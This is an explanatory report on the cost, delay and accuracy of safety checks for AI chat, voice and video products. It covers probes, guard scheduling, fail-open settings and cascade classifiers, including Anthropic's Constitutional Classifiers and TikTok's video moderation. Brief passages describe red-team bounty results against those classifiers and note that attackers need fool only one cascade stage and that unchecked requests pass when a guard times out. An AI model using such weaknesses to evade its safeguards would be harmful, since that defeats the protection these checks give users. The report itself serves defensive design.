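For 10 million requests processed one at a time, the separate pass would take about 266 hours of graphics processor time and the probe 39 minutes. In another run, the probe added 0.36% to the host model's 68.0 ms prefill. The middle option, the safety question, is much more attractive when requests are processed in groups. With 32 requests together, it takes less than a tenth as long as a separate pass.

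The measurements come from one machine and don't account for competition for hardware on a busy service. They also don't compare checks of equal accuracy. The probe saves time but not memory, since peak memory use was about 16.5 GiB with or without it.

#### Cheap monitors for text

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied this kind of saving for text in 2025. They trained monitors to detect requests for information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them harmless. The prompts were an early version of the training set for Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's separate screening models.

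One study compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. It also tested retraining only the host model's last layer, which lets the monitor share all the earlier computation. For commercial reasons, the costs it gives for methods that depend on the host's design are illustrative.

| Monitor | Overhead | Performance |
|---|---:|---|
| Probe with a moving average | about 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
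| Retrained last layer | about 4.25% | Similar to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Generally better with size |

If a probe averages its score over a long prompt, one harmful sentence among thousands of harmless words can have too little effect on the average to be detected. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues had the probe score each token, take a moving average over a short stretch of tokens, and keep the highest value. They tested only text, but the same problem could arise with pictures, since a harmful five-word question beside a photograph makes up less than 1% of the tokens.

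### What a cheap probe gives up

Zhang and colleagues found that their probes worked much less well on unfamiliar material, as measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen harmful input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

AUROC measures how well a check ranks inputs, regardless of the score a company chooses as its threshold for flagging. It is useful for comparing checks, but two checks with similar AUROCs can still differ in ways that matter in a product. On MSSBench, a test of requests whose safety depends on the situation in a picture, the Qwen3-VL-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.899 on new images, close to the 0.913 of a safety pass. But with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless inputs, the probe caught 29.9% of the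 harmful inputs and the safety pass caught 55.8%.

The difference arises because products can tolerate few false alarms, while AUROC also counts performance at false-positive rates no company would accept. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of AUROC that concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The extra safety pass can catch fewer harmful inputs than the probe. With SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, the probe caught 40.3% of harmful inputs on MSSBench and the safety pass caught 26.0%. A small model may be too weak to benefit from a safety prompt, so a company has to test both methods on the model it uses.

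Probes performed much worse when Zhang and colleagues trained them on one set of tests and used them on another. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the old threshold, one probe flagged 79.5% of harmless inputs. Resetting the threshold using labelled harmless examples from the new test brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful inputs on average. No threshold can fix a probe that ranks inputs badly, so the company would also need harmful examples from the new setting.

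Switching to a full safety pass doesn't remove this problem. When the researchers moved classifiers built on those passes between the two tests, recall fell to between 6.5% and 30.8%. A company should be wary of a check's published accuracy if it plans to use the check on different traffic.

Using the same photographs in the training and test data can hide the weakness. Doing so raised the Qwen probe's recall on MSSBench from 29.9% to 88.0%, because the probe had learned to recognise particular pictures. That would not help it screen new uploads.

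A probe needs access to the host model's activations, so a company that rents its host model from another provider usually can't install one. The probe's weights also fit only one host, so a company that changes models has to retrain the probe. The probe's score alone doesn't explain why an input is harmful. The host has to begin processing an input before the probe can check it, so the probe can't avoid that computation by rejecting the input first.

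Its resistance to deliberate attack is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues tested their monitors on prompts written by attackers who were targeting other systems and did not know about the probes. They warn that probes could be weaker under direct attack, partly because probes depend on the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Costs outside computing

A company also needs labelled examples to train and test a guard. It can generate many text examples artificially, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but harmful images are harder to obtain. Xu and colleagues searched a public collection of about 400 million images and kept a harmful example only when four models agreed on its category. They also labelled 2,863 test images by hand, spacing out the sessions to limit the psychological effect of viewing them.

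Zhu and colleagues used large AI models, including one with 397 billion parameters, to write the reasoning for their training examples. A model then reviewed and corrected the results over three rounds. This is one-off work, but a company has to repeat some of it when users find new ways to cause harm or when the company changes its rules.

A guard that follows written policies can reduce this upkeep. Xu and colleagues gave SafeVision descriptions of eight new categories, such as gambling and cults, with four written examples. Without retraining, the 8-billion-parameter version performed about as well as general-purpose models, but a 2-billion-parameter version kept using its old categories. The smaller guard is cheaper to run, but a company that often changes its policy may spend the savings on retraining it.

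False alarms also create work for people. Suppose the company in the daily-cost example checks 10 million harmless photographs and wrongly flags 1%. If one in twenty of the users flagged appeals, staff have 5,000 appeals to review each day. At three minutes per appeal and $20 an hour, the reviews cost $5,000 a day, more than the $3,694 the company pays for computing. In this invented case, halving the false-positive rate would save more money than halving the size of the guard.

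## How much delay a product can afford

Users notice when an answer is slow to start, but they never see the company's computing bill. A product's latency budget is the longest delay it can allow before its answer begins. This budget has to cover the network trip, any queue, the host model's prefill and any check that must finish before the answer starts.

A check can be slow without needing much computing, like the reasoning guard that took ten seconds in Na's comparison. Expensive checks can also run without adding any delay. If a large guard takes 400 ms on its own hardware while the host model takes 900 ms to start answering, the company pays for all the guard's computing but the user waits no longer.

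The delay also depends on where the guard runs. Cloudflare's gateway can check the text of requests to AI models with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, this typically adds about 500 ms per request, and more for long inputs, which the gateway splits into pieces and checks separately. When Zhang and colleagues ran an extra safety pass on a model of the same size, it took 96 ms, even though the input included an image. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues timed a single pass on their own graphics processor, while Cloudflare's guard runs as an online service and has to write out a verdict. Still, a company that rejects image checks as too slow may already be using a slower text check.

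*An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (Arora, 2025) reports an even longer delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds from a text guard in a real deployment. Arora questions whether the protection is worth having when modern host models already refuse many harmful requests.

### Budgets for chat, voice, video and documents

The budgets below are rough planning figures. Only the one for voice has much published measurement behind it.

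| Product | Budget | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Typed chat | 1 to 2 seconds | The user presses send |
| Live voice | About 1 second, ideally under half a second | The user stops speaking |
| Live video | As for voice, and checks must keep pace with the camera | The user stops speaking |
| Batch document processing | Hours | The company submits the job |

People using typed chat will tolerate some delay, because they expect a short pause after they press send. If a user uploads a photograph and then spends five seconds typing a question, the product can also use that time to check the photograph. It still has to check the photograph and question together once the user presses send, because each may be harmless alone but harmful in combination.

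The gap between speakers in conversation is usually about 200 ms, according to Levinson and Torreira (2015) in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. Producing speech takes more than 600 ms, so people must start preparing a reply before the other person has finished. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reports median gaps often under 300 ms. The average may be even shorter, since *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites a study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 ms.

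Voice models once seemed close to matching this. In OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company reported that GPT-4o could respond to speech in as little as 232 ms, and in 320 ms on average. Current models take longer in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists the time until each model's first sound:

| Voice model | Time to first audio |
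|---|---:|
| Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Live-1, two settings | 1.24 s and 1.34 s |

Artificial Analysis measured 1.49 seconds for a December 2024 version of GPT-4o, nearly five times OpenAI's average. Much of the difference probably comes from how each organisation tested, so these figures don't show that voice models have become slower.

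Live conversation benefits from delays below 500 ms, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Only two of the models that Artificial Analysis has timed are that fast, so 500 ms is better treated as a target than as a limit.

Users seem to prefer quick replies. Artificial Analysis (2026) asked people to compare voice models and found that faster ones generally had higher Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head choices. In that test, a Gemini model that took 0.96 seconds to reply was rated 1,046, while a Qwen model that took 1.54 seconds was rated 699. But the models differ in more than speed, and the current leaderboard has exceptions. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes 2.99 seconds and is rated 1,062, while Grok Voice 2.0 takes 0.70 seconds and is rated 991. An extra 100 ms for a safety check is therefore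 unlikely to ruin a voice product, although an extra second might.

Live video allows the same delay before an answer starts, but the check also has to keep up with the camera. At 96 ms per frame, one graphics processor can check about ten frames a second. If the camera sends 30 frames a second and the product checks them all, after one minute the processor has a backlog that would take nearly two more minutes to clear. To keep up, the company has to add processors or check fewer frames.

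Delay is a poor reason to leave documents unchecked in batch processing, because nobody is waiting for the model to start responding. Checking 10,000 single-page scans one after another would take 16 minutes at 96 ms each and 83 minutes at 500 ms each, so either check could run overnight on one processor. A guard that took ten seconds per page would need 28 hours on one processor, or seven hours on four.

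### Four ways to schedule a check

A company can choose how much of a check's delay the user experiences. In the table, *g* is the time the guard takes to check the input, and *m* is the time the host model takes to produce its first word. The table first uses the timings from Zhang and colleagues (96 ms for the guard and 68 ms for the host), then replaces the guard's time with Cloudflare's 500 ms. It assumes the guard and host don't compete for the same hardware.

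| Arrangement | Delay before the first word | *g* = 96 ms, *m* = 68 ms | *g* = 500 ms, *m* = 68 ms | What the user gets if the guard flags the request |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Check first | *g* + *m* | 164 ms | 568 ms | No answer |
| Check in parallel and hold the answer | The larger of *g* and *m* | 96 ms | 500 ms | No answer, but the host may already have used tools |
| Answer at once and cut off if flagged | *m* | 68 ms | 68 ms | The beginning of the answer |
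| Check afterwards | *m* | 68 ms | 68 ms | The whole answer |

#### Check first

Checking first gives the most protection, because the host model never starts on a flagged request. Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, points out that blocked requests also finish sooner this way. But most requests are harmless, and each of them has to wait the full *g*.

#### Check in parallel and hold the answer

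Running the guard at the same time as the host saves the shorter of their two run times. In both examples, this saves 68 ms, which is 41% of the wait with the fast guard but only 12% with the slow one.

Running the check in parallel saves more time when the host is slow. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to begin speaking at its lowest reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis. Checking first with a 500 ms guard would raise this to 1.62 seconds, while a parallel check would add no delay.

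This advantage can disappear when a provider speeds up its model. GPT-Realtime-2 took 2.33 seconds at high reasoning effort in May 2026, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, but Artificial Analysis now lists it at 1.14 seconds. A 1.42-second audio check would have added no delay in May and would now add 0.28 seconds.

The company also pays for the host's computing on requests that it later blocks. If the guard flags 1% of requests, this wastes at most roughly 1% of the host's work, which is a small expense for a faster product.

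Tools are a more serious problem, because withholding an agent's answer doesn't recall an email it has already sent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to run the check before the agent starts when starting it would be too costly or risky, and to run both in parallel when speed matters more. A developer could also let the host start writing but block it from using tools until the guard finishes.

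#### Answer at once and cut off if flagged

If the guard is slower than the host, the answer streams to the user for *g* − *m* before the product cuts it off. That is 28 ms with the fast guard and 432 ms with the slow one. If the host generates 100 tokens a second, the user sees about 3 tokens in the first case and 43 (roughly 30 words) in the second.

Whether this arrangement is acceptable depends on the harm the company is trying to prevent. Thirty words can reveal a home address or insult someone, but may be too little of a long set of instructions to be of much use.

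#### Check afterwards

This is offline monitoring, which adds no delay but lets the user receive the whole answer.

### Checking the answer as well

The four formulas cover checks on the input. Checking the answer adds a delay that depends on how much text the product holds back. If it holds back the whole answer, the guard can't begin until the host has finished writing, which takes three seconds for a 300-token reply at 100 tokens a second. A chat product that normally starts replying in 68 ms would then take more than three seconds to start.

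Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two ways around this for Azure customers. By default, Azure collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases it, so the user sees only checked text but receives it in bursts. With the asynchronous filter, Azure shows the text immediately and checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the answer within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the harmful passage. Microsoft recommends that applications then remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

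Microsoft suggests its default filter for public chatbots in regulated industries and its asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools. Both options apply only to text.

How Cloudflare handles streamed answers depends on which web address the application uses. If the request goes through the gateway's own address, Cloudflare holds back the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. If it goes through the general-purpose address, Cloudflare streams the full answer and only logs what the guard found. It checks and blocks prompts in both cases. A developer who uses the general-purpose address and has told Cloudflare to block harmful answers could therefore learn from the log that users have already read some.

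### Why speech and video are different

A typed message arrives all at once, but a spoken request may take ten seconds. A guard that checks audio in one-second pieces can process the first nine while the user is still talking, leaving only the last piece to check afterward. By contrast, AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds per recording in its developers' tests, so running it only after the user stopped talking would take longer than most current voice models need to start replying.

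Some checks suit this approach better than others. In 2024, OpenAI ran a classifier on GPT-4o's speech as the model produced it, and blocked the output if the model strayed from its approved voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the system caught every meaningful deviation. A wrong voice is audible in almost any stretch of speech, so the classifier doesn't have to wait for the end of a sentence.

The meaning of a request can depend on its last word. "What's the quickest way to poison the" might end with "rats in my barn" or "dog next door". A guard that flags the unfinished sentence will block people asking about pest control, while one that waits for the ending will use some of the delay the product can allow. A reasonable compromise is to process the words as they arrive but decide only when the sentence ends. If the guard stores its intermediate results, as host models do, the final decision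 requires little extra computation.

Video has the same problem over longer periods. A user might slowly film a table of objects and then ask "how do I buy this". The frames were harmless when the guard first checked them, so it has to keep some record of them to judge the question.

#### Conversations without clear turns

Some new voice models make it harder to tell when a request has ended. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 and now also offers to developers, can listen and speak at the same time, so a product that uses it has no obvious moment to check the user's input before the model responds.

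According to Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate messages from the user and the model, so a server divides up the conversation using partial transcripts and timing. The newest message stays provisional, and its words, its timing and the speaker it is attributed to can change as more speech arrives. The server finalises a message only after someone has been speaking long enough to be clearly identified.

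A safety check that reads the provisional message can act sooner, but the server may later correct the words it checked. Waiting for the final message lets the check include any corrections, though the conversation continues in the meantime. Uberti and Malkani don't specify which message OpenAI's safety checks use.

They explain that sound travels on a separate path, so a slow tool or supporting service can't interrupt the conversation. This keeps the conversation responsive, but a safety check outside that path can't delay the model's speech while it runs, so it has to intervene after the model has started talking.

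OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during a conversation on what the user and model say. If OpenAI detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI hasn't published how long these checks take, so we don't know how much a user might hear before an interruption.

GPT-Live also passes difficult questions to a larger model and keeps talking while it waits. OpenAI says those answers go through the larger model's own safeguards, which leaves more time to check the requests most likely to need expert knowledge. At launch, GPT-Live didn't support live video or screen sharing, which remained available in OpenAI's older voice modes.

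### How voice toolkits schedule their checks

Developers who build their own voice products often use a toolkit that controls when checks run. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes one that, by default, runs the developer's checks on the transcript of the model's reply every 100 characters and again at the end. If a check finds a violation, the toolkit cuts off the reply. OpenAI says the cutoff often comes before the user hears the harmful words, because the model usually produces text faster than it speaks.

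How often the toolkit stops harmful speech in time depends on how far the model's text is ahead of its audio. The first check covers 100 characters, which is about 17 words or seven seconds of speech. If the model writes three times as fast as it speaks and the check takes 500 ms, the user has heard about seven words by the time the check finishes, including any harmful ones. The toolkit can still stop the other ten.

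Developers can check less often to save money. Under the same assumptions, if they check every 500 characters instead, the user hears about 30 words before the first check finishes. They can also check only the complete transcript, which might not be ready until the user has heard much of the answer.

These built-in checks examine the model's output. Checking what the user says is harder because the transcript may arrive after the model has started to reply. OpenAI also warns that the transcript is only a rough guide to what the user said. A developer who wants to check the transcript first can turn off automatic replies. The toolkit then still detects when the user has finished speaking, but the application has to start the response.

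The gateway LiteLLM sets this up for developers who use its voice filter. It can also end the session as soon as a user breaks the rules or after a set number of violations.

Holding the reply in this way adds the transcription time to *g*. If transcription takes 300 ms, the guard 500 ms and the model 1,120 ms, the user waits 1.92 seconds, about twice the one-second budget. A developer whose application controls audio playback could instead start the model immediately and hold back its audio until the guard finishes. The wait would then fall to 1.12 seconds, because transcription and the guard together take less time than the model.

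OpenAI also runs its own classifiers on sessions on its live voice service and can halt a conversation that violates its rules, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). A developer's checks therefore add to OpenAI's, but the developer can't rely on OpenAI to enforce rules specific to their product.

The same release introduced short opening phrases, such as "let me check that", which GPT-Realtime-2 can speak while it works on a request. OpenAI intends them to fill the time the model spends reasoning or using tools, but a company could also use a fixed phrase to fill the time a safety check takes. "Let me check that" takes about a second and a half to say, which is long enough for a 500 ms guard to finish. If the guard then blocks the answer, the user has heard none of it.

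### When a check doesn't finish in time

Guards sometimes crash, lose their connection or take too long. A product that fails open then continues without the check, which keeps it working but lets unchecked requests reach the host model. A product that fails closed refuses the request instead.

Cloudflare lets customers tell its gateway to block, flag or ignore each category of harm, and these settings also determine what happens when the guard doesn't respond. If the customer has set at least one category to "block", the gateway blocks the request. If the customer has chosen only to flag harmful content, the request goes ahead unchecked. A company that chooses "flag" so it can review violations before it starts blocking users might not realise that it has also chosen to let requests through whenever the guard is unavailable.

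Microsoft says that if its Azure filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. Azure records the failure in an error message inside the response, but the response still carries the standard success code. An application that checks only that code will treat the unfiltered answer as a normal one.

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to developers. Its Guardrails library has a setting that raises an error when a check fails to run, so developers can choose how their application responds. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable. An agent's action can do damage that is hard to undo, so a delay or refusal is usually the smaller problem.

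When a product lets through requests it couldn't check in time, a strict time limit can reduce coverage without anyone noticing. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, 50,000 of them with an image, and allows each check 300 ms. The guard times out on 0.2% of text requests but 10% of those with images, which take longer to process. Each day, the company lets 1,900 text requests and 5,000 image requests through unchecked. It checks 99.3% of all requests but only 90% of those with images.

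Checks are more likely to time out on large files and at busy times, so the company can't assume that its results for checked images also apply to unchecked ones. It needs to count timeouts separately for each modality and include them when it reports the share of traffic it screens.

Failing closed in this example would turn away 6,900 requests a day, almost all of them harmless. The company could lower that number by giving image checks more time, since a user who has just uploaded a photo may tolerate another half-second. It could also remove an unchecked image and let the host answer the text alone, as long as it tells the user what happened. It could still fail closed for the most serious categories of harm, and for the rest let the request through and check the stored image later.

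## Cascades: a cheap check on everything, a costly check on a few

Slow, thorough image checks are practical if only a few images need them. In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks every input and passes some to a costly second stage. The share passed on is the escalation rate. Most inputs are harmless and easy to recognise as harmless, so a large guard model used as the second stage may need to examine only a small part of the traffic.

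### What a cascade saves and what it can miss

Suppose a first-stage check costs c1, a second-stage check costs c2, and the escalation rate is e. The company pays c1 for every input and c2 for the share e:

average cost = c1 + e × c2

Checking 10 million photographs a day with the guard alone costs $3,694. If a company adds a first stage that costs a tenth as much and escalates 5% of photographs to the guard, it pays $369 a day for the first stage and $185 for the guard, or $554 in all.

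A cascade saves less compute as the first stage escalates more inputs. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a text guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. On PolyGuard, a multilingual test, the small guard had to escalate 62% of prompts for the pair to reach an F1 of 81.1. Judging by parameter counts, that takes about 64% as much compute as running the large guard on everything. Tests contain a much higher share of harmful inputs than ordinary traffic does, so a real product would probably escalate less.

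A cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage, because the second stage never checks what the first stage clears. If the first stage escalates 80 of 100 harmful images, even a perfect second stage catches only 80. The second stage can also miss harmful images. Suppose the first stage escalates 95 of the 100, and the second stage would catch 80 if it checked them all. The cascade then catches between 75 and 80, depending on how many of those 80 are among the five the first stage cleared.

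The product blocks a harmless input only if both stages flag it, so the company can make the first stage very sensitive without refusing many innocent users. The added sensitivity sends more inputs to the second stage. Requiring both stages to flag an input also helps attackers, because they need to fool only one stage, and the first is usually easier to fool.

### Anthropic's cascade for weapons requests

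Anthropic has published costs, refusal rates and attack results for a cascade that protects its Claude models. The cascade screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's answer, with no cascade. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the classifiers, Sonnet blocked 95% of a set of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

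Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question, so Anthropic's researchers began the next generation by switching to a single classifier that reads both. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this raised the cost of screening by 50%.

To reduce the cost, the researchers added a first stage that costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If a second-stage check costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, the share the paper reports.

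This version cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. An updated second-stage classifier cut the cost threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives a factor of 2.3, though its inputs are rounded.

Halving the escalation rate would have reduced the total cost by only 12%, because the first stage accounted for most of it. The researchers instead replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost fell from 0.433 units to about 0.055. This eightfold saving, which the paper also reports, brings the total saving over the single classifier to about 40-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

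For escalated conversations, the system reaches its final verdict by combining the probe's score (weighted 55%) with the second classifier's (45%). The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone.

| System | Screening cost, first generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
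|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third compared with the rebuilt first-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%.

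#### How testers attacked it

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. An automated grader scored each answer on a checklist of key details, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as those from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five of the questions counted as a serious weakness.

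The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such method. It didn't work on all eight questions.

The two-stage cascade had almost the same rate of weaknesses as the single classifier, so its first stage doesn't seem to have let much more through. But the counts are so small that one more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate and put it above the single classifier's. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found methods that worked against the two-stage version across the questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

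*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no tests with images, audio or video. Some of the people who attacked the first generation tried putting text in images, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate result for those attempts. The published results are good evidence that a cascade can screen text cheaply, but they don't show whether the probe would escalate a harmful picture. Since probes transfer poorly, a company would have to test the probe on images before relying on it to screen them.

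### TikTok's search for similar videos

Video platforms have used cascades on non-text content at a very large scale. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe TikTok's version in *Filter-And-Refine*. It begins with a similarity search. A model converts each new video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar videos. The system compares this embedding with those of known harmful videos and excludes the video from further checks if it isn't close enough to any of them. Unlike a hash comparison, this search can find material that merely resembles a known example.

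The search removes 97.5% of traffic. The rest goes to a model that combines an image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model and outputs a single yes-or-no token. The probability of that token is the score, so the company can choose its own threshold.

Wang and colleagues report that their cascade uses 1.5% of the computing the large model would need to check every video. The formula gives a higher figure. If the second stage checks 2.5% of videos and each takes the usual amount of computing, the total is 2.5% plus whatever the search uses. The researchers don't explain the difference. The escalated videos may have been shorter than average, or the estimate for checking every video may have included spare capacity for busy periods. A company planning its own cascade should plan for a share of computing at least as large as the share of videos it expects to escalate.

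In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system increased automatic moderation actions by an average of 41%, with a range of 22% to 66%. Precision rose by 19%, so the extra actions weren't just false alarms.

Neither figure measures how many harmful videos the first stage discarded. The 50,000 videos in the offline test came from those the first stage had already sent to the next stage, so the test couldn't count the first stage's misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage leaves a risk of "missed detection".

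Even a tiny error rate among discarded videos can mean that the first stage misses a large share of the harmful ones. Suppose a platform receives a million videos and the first stage escalates 25,000, of which 2,000 are harmful. If one in a thousand of the other 975,000 is harmful, the first stage has missed 975 harmful videos and its recall is 67%. To estimate how many it missed, the platform has to run the second stage or human reviewers on a random sample of discarded videos.

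#### Harm that resembles nothing in the collection

A similarity search works best when the platform already has good examples. In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested TikTok's search on three harmful trends. The search found more than 95% of the videos in each trend, while an ordinary classifier found less than 3%. Staff could also set up the search for a new trend within a day, while updating a classifier took five days on average.

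But someone first has to notice the trend and supply examples. Liang and colleagues chose them by looking for clusters of similar videos, checking which past examples had led to correct matches, and asking moderators. Until the collection includes a similar example, the first stage may not send a new kind of harmful video to the second, even if the second stage would have recognised it.

#### A stronger first stage

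ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has since described a system whose first stage includes running a 7-billion-parameter model on every video. The model writes a short description of each video, which the system combines with other signals to decide what to escalate. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the model's cost at about $180 per million videos and estimate that GPT-4.1 would cost $4,830 for the same work.

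Adding the model raised the first stage's recall from 72.3% to 78.2% in a simulation. Among violations that had previously gone undetected, recall rose from 33.3% to 59.8%. The new first stage still misses about 22 of every 100 violating videos, and improving the later stages can't recover them.

Part of that loss comes from the chosen threshold. Yang and colleagues measured recall at a precision of 65%, which is strict for a first stage. A lower threshold would catch more violations, but it would also send more harmless videos to the later stages.

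### Escalating the doubtful cases

A first stage can also settle the clear cases in both directions and escalate only those it is unsure about. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a system for ByteDance in *COEF-VQ*. They measured doubt with entropy, which for a choice between two labels is:

entropy = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the first stage gives to "inappropriate". With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when the first stage is certain and 1 when it gives both labels equal probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the cascade escalates videos for which p is between about 15% and 85%.

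At that threshold, the first stage escalated only 2.2% of videos. At 70% precision, the cascade found 65.2% of inappropriate videos, slightly more than the 62.2% that the large model found by checking everything. At 80% precision, the cascade found 43.9% and the large model 53.1%. When the first stage escalated 5.2% of videos instead, the cascade found 52.0% at the same precision. A company therefore needs to test a cascade at the precision it intends to use.

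Dong and colleagues also ran the cascade on the live platform for ten days. It needed at most 5% of the graphics processors the large model would have needed to check all traffic. Views of inappropriate videos were 9.9% lower than with the small model alone.

#### SafeLens: fast and slow checks on video

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *SAFELENS*, a video guard with six harmful categories and one safe category. A 2-billion-parameter model processes frames from the video once, and a probe on its activations estimates the probability of each category. If any category reaches 90%, the guard outputs it. Otherwise, another model captions the frames, and the 2-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning before choosing a category.

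| | Average time per video | Average accuracy on 535 AI-generated videos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast stage alone | 0.04 s | 73.1% |
| Slow stage alone | 5.02 s | 76.7% |
| Cascade | 1.76 s | 76.7% |

The cascade matched the slow stage's accuracy in about a third of the time, averaging 1.76 seconds per video, which implies that it escalated about 34% of videos. About two-thirds of videos get a verdict almost immediately and the rest take about five seconds, so a live product with a one-second budget would still keep a third of its users waiting too long.

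Nahin and colleagues used a separate set of 644 real videos to measure how often the fast stage was right about the videos it settled. Multiplying its error rate on those videos by the share it settled gives the share of all videos that received a wrong verdict and no second check.

| Probability needed to skip the slow stage | Videos settled by the fast stage | Accuracy on those videos | Wrong verdicts with no second check, share of all videos |
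|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 96.9% | 85.7% | 13.9% |
| 60% | 92.6% | 87.1% | 11.9% |
| 70% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 79.5% | 91.2% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 67.4% | 94.9% | 3.4% |

The wrong verdicts include false alarms and harmful videos in the wrong category, as well as harmful videos that the guard called safe.

The cascade was most accurate on these videos at a threshold of 60%, although a higher threshold looks better in this table. Its accuracy at 60% was 82.9%, compared with 81.9% for the slow stage alone. The slow stage raised more false alarms, recognising 73.6% of safe videos as safe, compared with 83.5% for the fast stage. Sending a video to the slow stage helps only if that stage is better at judging that kind of video.

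SafeLens also reduces time much more than computation. With the 60% threshold, average time fell by about 92%, from 5.4 seconds to 0.41, but computation fell by only 37%, from 16.6 trillion operations per video to 10.5 trillion. The slow stage spends most of its time generating text, but most of the computation goes to processing the video, which the fast stage still has to do. A probe on the host model avoids this extra processing.

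Na recommends a similar approach for images, with a fast guard that always runs and written reasoning only for prompts whose intent is unclear. Written reasoning didn't improve Na's checks on answers, so a company could skip the slow stage when checking answers.

### When the first stage can't see the image

A company with a text guard might add an image-capable guard as a second stage. It could then say that its cascade screens images, even though the first stage would read only the accompanying text to decide which images to escalate.

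Suppose a million requests arrive, of which 100,000 include an image and 1,000 are harmful. Of the harmful requests, 600 have harmful text and no image. The other 400 have a harmful image with harmless text, such as "what does this say?". The text guard escalates 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones.

The text guard can't distinguish the 400 requests with harmful images from harmless requests, so it escalates 5% of them, or 20. It also escalates 540 of the 600 harmful texts. If the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, it catches 486 of the texts and 18 of the images. The cascade's overall recall is then 50%, but its recall for harmful images is 4.5%.

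Even a perfect second stage would catch only 20 of the 400 images. This is because the text guard does no better than choosing 5% of requests at random when the harm is only in the image.

The company can fix this by escalating every request with an image to the second stage, or by replacing the text guard on those requests with a small guard that reads both image and text. In the table, a text check costs 1 unit, a small image check 5 and a second-stage check 20. The small image guard escalates 70% of harmful images and 5% of harmless requests.

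| Arrangement | Escalation rate | Average cost | Harmful texts caught, of 600 | Harmful images caught, of 400 | Overall recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text guard first | 5% | 2.0 | 486 | 18 | 50% |
| Small image guard for requests with images | 5% | 2.4 | 486 | 252 | 74% |
| Text guard first, but escalate every image | 14.5% | 3.9 | 486 | 360 | 85% |
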